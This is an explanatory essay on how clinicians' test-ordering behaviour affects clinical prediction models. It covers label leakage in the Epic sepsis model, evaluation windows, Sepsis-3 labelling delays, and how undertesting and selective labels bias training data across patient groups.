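Suppose doctors at a hospital are worried about 100 of every 1,000 patients and therefore order a blood gas test for them. Of those 100 patients, 20 die, and of the other 900, 18 die. A model whose only input is whether a patient had the test learns to predict a 20 percent risk of death for tested patients and 2 percent for the rest, with an AUROC of 0.72.

The hospital then starts to test all its surgical patients as well, which adds 300 people, of whom 6 die. Of the 400 patients now tested, 26 die, a risk of 6.5 percent. The model still gives each of them a risk of 20 percent, so it predicts 80 deaths. Its AUROC drops to 0.65, although the same 38 patients die. If the hospital tested everyone, the AUROC would be 0.5. A change in the price of a test or in staffing at night could have similar effects.

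Moving a model to another hospital can cause the same kind of failure. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. When they selected the images so that pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system as in the other, the models scored better on new images from those two systems, but not on images from a third. The models improved by recognising which system an image came from, and this did not help with images from the third.

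### Who can use the information in an order

Agniel and colleagues argue that ordering patterns contain information about patients, so analysts should not treat them as noise. Their argument holds for forecasts used by people who don't already know what the doctors think. A manager planning beds for next week needs to know how many patients will stay, and can use a forecast even if it comes from doctors' worries. Researchers who have insurance claims but no test results could also use short gaps between repeat tests to guess which results were abnormal. Somebody has to check either model regularly and retrain it when ordering habits change.

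Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues have the better case when the model's user is the doctor who placed the order. A model that raises its estimate of a patient's risk because the doctor ordered a troponin test is repeating the doctor's own suspicion. The order may also keep the estimate misleadingly high after the result comes back normal and the doctor rules out a heart attack. The doctor may then order more tests to explain the high estimate, which changes the ordering behaviour that the model learned from. However, neither group asked doctors for their own predictions, so neither measured how little such a model would tell doctors.

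Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that calculates an hourly risk score from patterns such as how often and when nurses assess a patient. The score shows the whole team when nurses are worried about a patient, which their colleagues may not otherwise know. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a randomised trial of 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital in the units that used CONCERN, compared with 0.95 percent in the others.

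This is strong evidence that process data (records of what staff did and when) can help patients. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it doesn't show that nurses' behaviour predicts decline better than vital signs do. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* also reports a 24.9 percent higher risk of unanticipated transfers to intensive care. Staff may have rescued patients earlier, or the scores may have prompted some unnecessary transfers.

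Process data are least suitable for finding patients whom everyone has overlooked. If nobody suspects a disease, nobody orders the tests for it, and the lack of orders lowers the patient's predicted risk. A sepsis alarm that relies on orders for blood cultures or antibiotics has this weakness, and labeling untested patients as healthy in the training data may hide it.

### Comparing models with and without process data

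Developers can find out how much a model depends on clinicians' behaviour by training three versions on the same patients: one with only measurements, one with only process data and one with both. All three are necessary. Suppose the process version has an AUROC of 0.85 and the combined version 0.86. If the measurements alone also give 0.85, the developer can drop the process data and lose almost no accuracy. If the measurements alone give 0.70, most of the model's accuracy depends on what clinicians have already done.

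Badgeley and colleagues made a similar comparison for hip fractures. A model that used process data such as the scanner and order priority, but not the image, reached an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. A hospital that saw only the combined score might have thought the model was good at reading X-rays.

The version without process data is difficult to build. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes adding a flag for each missing value to models that predict bloodstream infections. Leaving out these flags is not enough if the software enters −1 for every test that nobody ordered, because the model can still use the −1 to identify those tests. Entering a typical normal value causes a similar problem, because unusually many patients will then have exactly that value. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The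 Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that filled-in values for a test reveal nothing about who had it only if they have the same distribution as the measured values. But untested patients are often healthier, so values filled in this way will often be wrong.

Shahin and colleagues also prove that if doctors' decisions to order a test depend on the likely result, it is impossible to tell from one set of records how much of the predictive information comes from the value and how much from the order. The records don't include the results that untested patients would have had. The high-risk patients among them might have had very abnormal values or ordinary ones, and the records would look the same. A model can still make accurate forecasts at the hospital where it was trained, but the missing results limit what anyone can conclude about why those forecasts are accurate.

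Tests that a hospital gives every patient avoid the problem, because having the test doesn't distinguish one patient from another. Many hospitals do a basic blood panel at nearly every admission, so a developer could train the measurements-only version on those results. If a hospital introduced routine testing one ward at a time, developers could also check whether the model's accuracy fell in each ward when that ward switched.

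## The Epic sepsis model and clinicians' prior suspicion

Sepsis can kill within hours, and early antibiotics improve survival, so many American hospitals use software that warns clinicians when a patient may be developing it. One of the most widely used systems is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health record. A warning is most useful before clinicians suspect sepsis, but for years the usual evaluations of the model also counted predictions made after clinicians had ordered tests or antibiotics.

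### When sepsis begins

No single test shows when an infection becomes sepsis. The early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes. Researchers therefore date the onset with rules that combine several entries in a patient's record. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three common rules to the same 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

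| Definition | Main use | What sets the onset time | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 1.7 hours |

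Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic if their organ failure score rises by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. The record has no field for suspicion, so the rule uses antibiotics and an order for a culture (a test for bacteria in blood or another body fluid) as evidence of it. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event therefore miss septic patients whom nobody tested or treated.

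In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues dated the onset of sepsis in three slightly different ways, all based on the same Sepsis-3 definition, and found that the choice changed how well models performed.

### The first version of the model

The original Epic model is a logistic regression that gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8.

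The model's training labels came from billing codes, whose meaning for sepsis varies between hospitals and over time. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated the model, concluded that Epic had trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

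The first large outside evaluation was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

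Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Identifying the 183 patients could have been a real benefit, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of them.

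### Accuracy before and after clinicians act

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the Epic sepsis model warns of sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9 percent) involved sepsis. Patients were counted as having sepsis if they met either the Adult Sepsis Event criteria or criteria based on SEP-1. The study excluded patients who already had sepsis on admission.

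The researchers treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 3,193 cases (84.8 percent), clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the first was most often for a lactate test.

Kamran and colleagues then took each patient's highest score within a given window, because a hospital's alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. They compared three windows.

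| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from patients who had been under treatment for sepsis for days, so it is irrelevant to early warning. The second row is the usual test, and its result is close to that of the 2021 evaluation. In the third row, 5 percent of the flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so the model did no better than picking patients at random.

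Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's accuracy in the usual test came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis. They suspect that the model uses clinicians' orders to predict sepsis, which would be label leakage.

### Other explanations for the drop

A model could also do worse in the earliest window because it has less data. At the first sign of treatment, the records of patients with sepsis contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders. By the time they met the sepsis criteria, the median was 79.

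Using the highest score is also a problem because a longer window gives more chances for a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, and most had their first treatment order even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the study used their whole stay, it was comparing the highest of about 15 scores with the highest of about 258. The published percentages suggest that it did use the whole stay, because they imply that the model flagged about a fifth of the patients without sepsis in each of the three windows, while the share of sepsis patients flagged fell from 79 to 20 percent.

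Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold in any five-hour period, and a patient about to develop sepsis has a 10 percent chance. The model then correctly ranks the second patient as higher risk. But over 17 periods, or about 86 hours, the first patient has a 29 percent chance of at least one alert if the periods are independent, while the patient with sepsis, observed for one period, has only a 10 percent chance. Real scores change slowly, which makes the effect smaller, but a model that ranks patients correctly at every hour could still have an AUROC below 0.5.

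The bias is in the opposite direction in the first window, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours. The 0.87 is therefore probably too high and the 0.47 too low.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured this bias in a different sepsis model, using intensive-care data. The researchers paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and ended both records at the same number of hours after admission. This raised the AUROC calculated from each patient's highest score by 0.04 in data from MIMIC, the Boston database, and by 0.08 in data from Berlin. The same increase would raise Epic's 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55, which is still very poor. The correction for Michigan might be larger, because lengths of stay differed more there.

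Kamran and colleagues made two checks. First, they divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by how many orders their records contained when treatment began. In every group, the AUROC was lower before treatment than before the criteria were met, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. This check is weak because, even within a group, the later window contained more data. The researchers also compared each group with all the patients without sepsis, so the difference in length of stay remained.

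The second, more informative check used a simple baseline model built from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, without any orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, a loss of 0.09, while the Epic model lost 0.15. Because the baseline model used no current orders, its loss gives a rough estimate of the effect of shorter windows and thinner records alone. That leaves about 0.06 of the Epic model's loss for its reliance on orders. The split is approximate, since having less data may not reduce accuracy equally in two models with different inputs.

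The results for individual orders are harder to interpret. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.53 with only scores from before the blood culture order, and 0.61 with only scores from before the fluids order. Kamran and colleagues note that doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. For fluids, only 29 percent of the patients with sepsis had an order, and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so removing scores from after the order changed little, whether or not the model used the order.

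At Michigan, the first version of the model gave little or no useful warning before treatment began. The reason is less well established: copying clinicians' suspicion probably contributed, but more than half of the drop also occurred in a model that had no access to clinicians' orders.

### Evidence that the alerts help patients

Epic replied to the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had used the same model in other ways. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that published studies had found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44 percent lower and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

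The figure for deaths comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider the study at high risk of bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the hospital may have begun detecting milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

There is better evidence that Epic's warnings speed up treatment. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard sepsis care with or without the warning system, according to AJMC. MetroHealth reports that emergency patients in the warning group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

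These results are compatible with the Michigan study. MetroHealth sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as treating clinicians, and an alert can speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotic. The trial tested the model together with this alert system, so it doesn't show that the model detected sepsis before clinicians did. The Michigan study measured the timing and accuracy of the scores, so it can't show whether patients benefit from an alert.

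### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic also replaced the old training label with Sepsis-3. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a spokesperson called Sepsis-3 the best definition for the model, based on advice from doctors at leading healthcare organisations. The inputs still include medications given and procedures performed, so the model's predictions may still partly reflect what clinicians suspect.

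Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated Epic sepsis model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The researchers counted an order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

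| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis | 0.7 days | 1.0 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Among patients whose sepsis the model detected, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. The old version did worse on the same patients at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. This is good evidence that the new version is informative before treatment starts.

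The improvement since the 2024 study is smaller than a comparison of 0.47 with 0.80 suggests, because the patients were different. Kamran and colleagues studied only people admitted to hospital, whereas Wong and colleagues included emergency patients who went home within hours. A model can easily tell a sprained ankle from sepsis. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the new version's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are more relevant to doctors on a ward.

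Wong and colleagues also had to exclude between 9.8 and 30.1 percent of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. The hospitals were acting on the alerts during the study, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 label, the alerts may have helped create some of the cases that the model appeared to predict. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

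Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test on the new version and found no loss of accuracy, at least under Sepsis-3, when they counted only scores from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This result was almost guaranteed because they had set the Sepsis-3 onset at the culture or antibiotics, so the standard test had already removed nearly all the scores from after those orders.

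A cut-off at the first lactate order was a more independent test, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Even this drop may not show that the model relied on the order. In the same analysis, a measure of precision that depends on the prevalence of sepsis rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the researchers were now comparing only patients who had a lactate test. Those patients are sicker and more alike, so they would be harder for any model to rank.

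The choice of sepsis definition affected the AUROC about as much as the choice of hospital did. For the same scores and visits, the AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

### One score per patient or one score per hour

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in two ways on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, and the hospitals had not retrained it on their own patients.

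For each visit, the first test used the highest score in the eight hours before onset if the patient had sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay otherwise. The AUROC was 0.86. Unlike the Michigan inpatients in the 2024 study, most patients without sepsis left within a few hours, so they had little time to accumulate false alarms.

In the second test, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour after arrival, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. The average was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

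Other hour-by-hour results for the new version are much better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within 8. Both groups used versions retrained on local data, which probably explains part of the difference. They also pooled scores from different times in the stay, which is another likely reason. At Tufts, the hospital group that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 72 percent of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model was much more likely to raise an alert in the first two hours than later. Pooling raises the AUROC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, even if those scores don't distinguish the new arrivals who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

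### When the label comes too late

Training on Sepsis-3 labels removes the dependence on billing codes, but these labels can place the onset of sepsis later than clinicians would want to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

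Suppose a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria at 4 p.m., but the doctor, like the clinicians in the survey, starts antibiotics at 9 a.m. A developer trains a model to predict sepsis within the next six hours. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes a public dataset labelled this way, with hours marked positive from six hours before onset and negative before that. Under this labelling, the patient's positive hours begin at 10 a.m., an hour after the doctor started antibiotics.

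A warning at 8 a.m. could have helped the doctor, but that hour is labelled "no sepsis", so training penalises the model for giving a high score then. If the model raises its score only after the antibiotics appear in the record, all its high scores fall in positive hours. Testing against the same labels would reward the same behaviour. A test based on the highest score before onset would count the 8 a.m. warning as correct, but it would give the same credit to one at 11 a.m.

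The 7.0-hour figure may overstate how early doctors act in practice. The survey covered only eight cases, all of them real sepsis, and a clinician reading a prepared description has fewer distractions than one on a busy ward. At Michigan, half of the antibiotic orders for patients with sepsis came at least 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and a quarter more than 11 hours before. The studies defined sepsis differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But if doctors on the ward start treatment hours later than their colleagues would recommend, a model could be useful in that interval, provided its training label allows it to alert them in time.

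A developer could set the onset at the first treatment order, as Epic did for its first version. This removes the delay but still limits the label to sepsis that clinicians noticed. Weissman and colleagues instead recommend predicting outcomes that match bedside decisions. A developer could ask several clinicians to review a sample of charts and mark when treatment should have started, but this would be slow and the clinicians would sometimes disagree.

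Hospitals can improve their tests of the model without new labels. For each hour before the first treatment order, they could compare patients who later developed sepsis with others who had been in hospital equally long and also had no such order yet. This would combine the cut-off used by Kamran and colleagues with the hourly comparison used by Tuttle and colleagues. It would still count as healthy any patient whose sepsis nobody tested for or treated.

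## Patients who were never tested and are labelled healthy

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes models that predict infections caught in hospital and, like sepsis models, count untested patients as healthy. Patients with a positive laboratory result get the label 1, and everyone else gets a 0, including patients whose doctors never ordered the test.

Developers label untested patients healthy partly because leaving them out would discard most of the data. Emergency doctors, for example, order a blood culture at only about one visit in ten. The label is also usually correct, because most untested patients don't have the disease. But when a doctor decides not to test a patient who is ill, that patient is falsely labelled healthy in the training data.

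### Training only on tested patients

Selective labels, such as the results of tests that doctors chose to order, also occur outside medicine. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give an example from the courts, where data on released defendants can't show whether those kept in jail would have reoffended. Statisticians have studied the medical version as "verification bias" since at least the early 1980s.

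Training only on tested patients avoids false "healthy" labels, but the model may fail on patients who were never tested. In a hypothetical example, doctors use ECGs and symptoms to decide which patients need cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked heart arteries.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tested | 60 | 600 |
| Ill, among the tested | 40 (67%) | 200 (33%) |
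| Untested | 940 | 400 |
| Ill, among the untested | 10 (1%) | 20 (5%) |

Doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if the symptoms are very worrying, so most of the few they test are ill. A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients therefore learns that a normal ECG means a higher risk, although among untested patients it means a lower one.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among such patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among 65,854 visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models' scores predicted major cardiac events in the next 30 days with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

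A second experiment supports their explanation. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.31 in the untested patients, while models trained on three types of heart attack had 0.68 to 0.71. However, a cardiac event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. The three original models also ranked patients' risk of death worse than chance, so frailty may be part of the reason. If doctors avoid invasive procedures in very frail patients, a model that predicts who gets a stent will give those patients low scores.

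### Testing rates and undertesting

Counting untested patients as healthy lets a developer train on every patient, but it causes a different problem when doctors test some groups more than others. Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", because the true condition of untested patients is hidden, or censored. They call a group "undertested" if doctors test its members less often than members of another group at the same risk.

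The next example has three groups of 1,000 patients. One in five high-risk patients has the disease and, for simplicity, no low-risk patient does. Doctors test 10 percent of low-risk patients in every group.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of high-risk patients tested | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Overall testing rate | 45% | 24% | 24% |
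| Patients who are ill | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Ill patients labelled 1 | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Ill patients labelled 0 | 20 | 8 | 44 |

Doctors test group A almost twice as often as group B, and this difference in testing rates is disparate censorship. But doctors apply the same standard to both groups and miss a fifth of the cases in each, so group B is not undertested. Groups B and C are tested at the same rate, so there is no disparate censorship between them, but group C is undertested. It has twice as many cases as group B, yet the labels make the two groups look almost equally healthy.

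Comparing overall testing rates can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Testing fewer patients in one group does not make the labels wrong if doctors leave out only healthy ones.

### When groups are identical

The theory of Chang and colleagues uses five variables for each patient: the group *A*, the features *X*, whether a doctor ordered the test *T*, whether the patient has the disease *Y*, and the training label *Ỹ*. In their causal diagram, arrows run from the features to the disease, and from both the features and the group to the decision to test. The label depends on the disease and the test. It equals *Y* if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise. The researchers assume that the test is always right, so for patients with the same features in the same group,

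probability of a positive label = true risk × probability of a test.

This equation is the earlier one for diagnosis codes, with no false positives and with the testing rate in place of coding sensitivity. It also assumes that doctors know nothing about the patient's risk beyond the features in the record, which is often untrue, as the blood counts ordered at 4 a.m. showed. Doctors who use what they see at the bedside may miss fewer cases than the equation predicts.

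Suppose two groups have the same features, and any given set of features implies the same risk in both. Undertesting one group then creates no gap in the model's accuracy between them, provided the model cannot tell them apart. For example, take equal numbers of high-risk patients from groups B and C, where 16 percent of those in B and 9 percent of those in C have a positive label. A model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts the average, 12.5 percent, for all of them. This is well below the true rate of 20 percent, but the error is the same for both groups.

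If the model can tell the groups apart, it learns 16 percent for group B and 9 percent for group C. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a medical imaging experiment that supports this, in which a quarter of one group's positive cases were marked negative. The effect depended on how easily the model could distinguish the groups, and its performance on mislabelled groups mostly recovered when it could apply what it had learned from the correctly labelled group.

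### When features or risks differ

Groups are rarely identical. They may differ in age, income or blood pressure, even if the same features imply the same risk in each group. Chang and colleagues prove that, when groups differ in this way and their other assumptions hold, a gap in accuracy can appear if the undertested group is at higher risk, but not if it is at lower risk.

They examined this in a simulation with ten features, training each model on 2,000 simulated patients and evaluating it on 20,000. Every patient with a risk score above 5 had the disease. In the low-risk group, doctors tested all of these patients. In the high-risk group, doctors tested everyone above a stricter cut-off but only 5 percent of the patients below it.

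| Cut-off for testing the high-risk group | Share of that group wrongly labelled healthy | AUROC, low-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| 5.8 | 14.5% | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| 6.6 | 46.2% | 0.951 | 0.968 |
| 7.0 | 68.3% | 0.850 | 0.900 |

The gap between the groups grew from 0.7 to 5.0 points, but the fully tested group ended up with the lower AUROC. This is probably because most of its cases had scores just above 5. The training data included many high-risk patients with scores in that range who had the disease but were labelled 0, so the model learned to classify such patients as healthy. Undertesting one group can harm another that shares the same model, and a gap in AUROC isn't enough to identify which group's labels are wrong.

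Only extreme errors produced a large gap. Even with 46 percent of the high-risk group mislabelled, the gap was only 1.8 points. When the researchers undertested the low-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded about 1 point, even though doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases.

These gaps are small partly because of a simplification in the simulation, where the features determine exactly who is ill. No healthy patient is labelled ill, while at least 5 percent of the patients at any given disease-level score are. With unlimited data, a flexible model could therefore learn to rank every case above every non-case. Real features give only the probability of illness, so if undertesting has made a high risk look low, more data would not correct the ranking.

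The same features can also indicate different risks in different groups. Chang and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, whose symptoms may differ between women and men. If doctors order tests according to the true pattern of risk in each group, no gap should appear between the groups. But if they decide which women to test by looking for symptoms typical of men, they will miss women at high risk, and the model will learn the same mistake.

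The researchers simulated this by giving one group a different rule for who has the disease. They made it by rotating the original rule in four of the ten features. The table gives the median gap in AUROC between the groups, in percentage points.

| Rotation of the rule | No stricter cut-off for the second group | Strictest cut-off for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical groups) | 0.2 | 14.3 |
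| 90° | 6.2 | 21.5 |
| 180° | 13.4 | 26.6 |

Here the undertested group had the lower AUROC. The 14.3-point gap in the top row seems to contradict the result for identical groups. It probably arose because the model also received each patient's group, as the theory for this setting assumes, and so could learn separately from the second group's poor labels.

### How low scores could reduce testing

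Chang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels could make undertesting worse. Suppose a hospital advises doctors to test any high-risk patient with a score above 10 percent. A model that can distinguish groups B and C gives high-risk patients a score of 16 percent in group B and 9 percent in group C, although the true risk is 20 percent in both. Doctors who follow the advice will test group B's high-risk patients and stop testing group C's. The next year's data will contain no positive results for group C, and a model retrained on those data will estimate group C's risk as near zero. As with faulty codes, the hospital's own checks will not reveal the mistake.

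The researchers did not observe this loop in a hospital, and it depends on how doctors use the scores. Many warning systems prompt extra tests but do not advise against any. Under such a system, a low score would leave group C's testing rate unchanged, while group B would receive the extra tests. The loop also requires the hospital to retrain the model on data collected while doctors were using it.

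A related simulation confirms that using a model can remove the labels needed to check it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) used Stanford records to train models that advise doctors to skip blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, only the patients with the least certain predictions still have test results. The AUROC measured on those patients was up to 20 percent too low, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a good model. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in group C because the simulation excluded untested patients instead of counting them as healthy.

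### Testing rates in Ann Arbor and Boston

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examines whether two emergency departments tested similar Black and White adults differently. It covers 541,310 visits to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor and 336,824 to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital that supplies the MIMIC data.

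White patients received almost every test more often, but their median age was also nine years higher and nurses had rated their cases slightly more urgent. The researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of urgency). They dropped visits without a match, leaving 141,510 in Ann Arbor and 94,320 in Boston.

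| Test | Ann Arbor, White minus Black | Boston, White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 2.0 points (1.6 to 2.5) | 1.7 points (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Metabolic panel | 1.9 points (1.4 to 2.4) | 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.1) |
| Blood culture | 0.7 points (0.4 to 1.1) | 0.9 points (0.5 to 1.2) |
| Troponin | −2.2 points (−2.7 to −1.8) | −2.1 points (−2.6 to −1.6) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. Matching removed most of the differences. In Boston, for example, the gap in blood count testing was 9.1 points before matching. White patients had more troponin tests before matching but fewer afterwards.

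The remaining gaps were similar at two hospitals, so they are unlikely to be chance, but they could have causes other than bias. Two patients of the same age with "abdominal pain" and the same triage score can still differ in medical history or in how ill they look. The triage score could itself be biased, although the results were similar without it. Hospitals also admitted more of the White patients, even after matching, and admission usually brings more tests. This difference in admissions accounts for part of the gap, but the decision to admit could be biased too.

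### What small gaps mean for the labels

In the matched Boston visits, 10.3 percent of White patients and 9.5 percent of Black patients had a blood culture. If the ratio between these rates held at every level of risk, a model of bloodstream infection that could identify a patient's race would underestimate Black patients' risk by about 8 percent relative to White patients'. It would rank a Black patient below a lower-risk White patient only when their true risks differed by less than about 8 percent.

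But the effect on the labels could be much larger than the average suggests, or there could be none. Suppose 2 percent of patients had a bloodstream infection. If all the missing cultures were among those patients, doctors would have failed to test nearly half of the infected Black patients they would have tested if those patients had been White. If all the missing cultures were among healthy patients, the labels would be unaffected. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences could represent undertesting or overtesting.

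A much larger study, *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024), has the same ambiguity. It examined 3.7 million hospital encounters in four American states, all ending without a specific explanation for the patient's chest pain, abdominal pain, fainting or nausea. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients had 26 percent lower odds than White patients of having received a related scan, endoscopy or stress test. There was no difference among inpatients.

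These patients left without a specific diagnosis, so their tests had presumably found nothing. The researchers conclude that doctors may overtest White patients and may also miss more disease in Black patients. Only missed disease would put false "healthy" labels into the training data, because an extra negative test just confirms the label a patient would have received anyway.

In intensive care, the differences are again small. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) examines lactate tests in 15,601 MIMIC patients with sepsis. After adjustment for illness severity and other factors, Black patients had 19 percent higher odds than White patients of being tested on the first day (confidence interval 6 to 34 percent). Asian and Hispanic patients did not differ clearly from White patients. Women were as likely as men to have a first test, but had repeat tests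 about 6 percent less often. The researchers say that these differences may not matter clinically.

Planned admissions had 70 percent more lactate tests than others, a far larger difference than any by race or sex. The first-day result needs some caution because the paper's patient summary lists no missing lactate values for that day, which is hard to reconcile with an analysis of who was tested. The study also included only patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, so doctors had already suspected an infection in all of them. It therefore can't show whether doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group.

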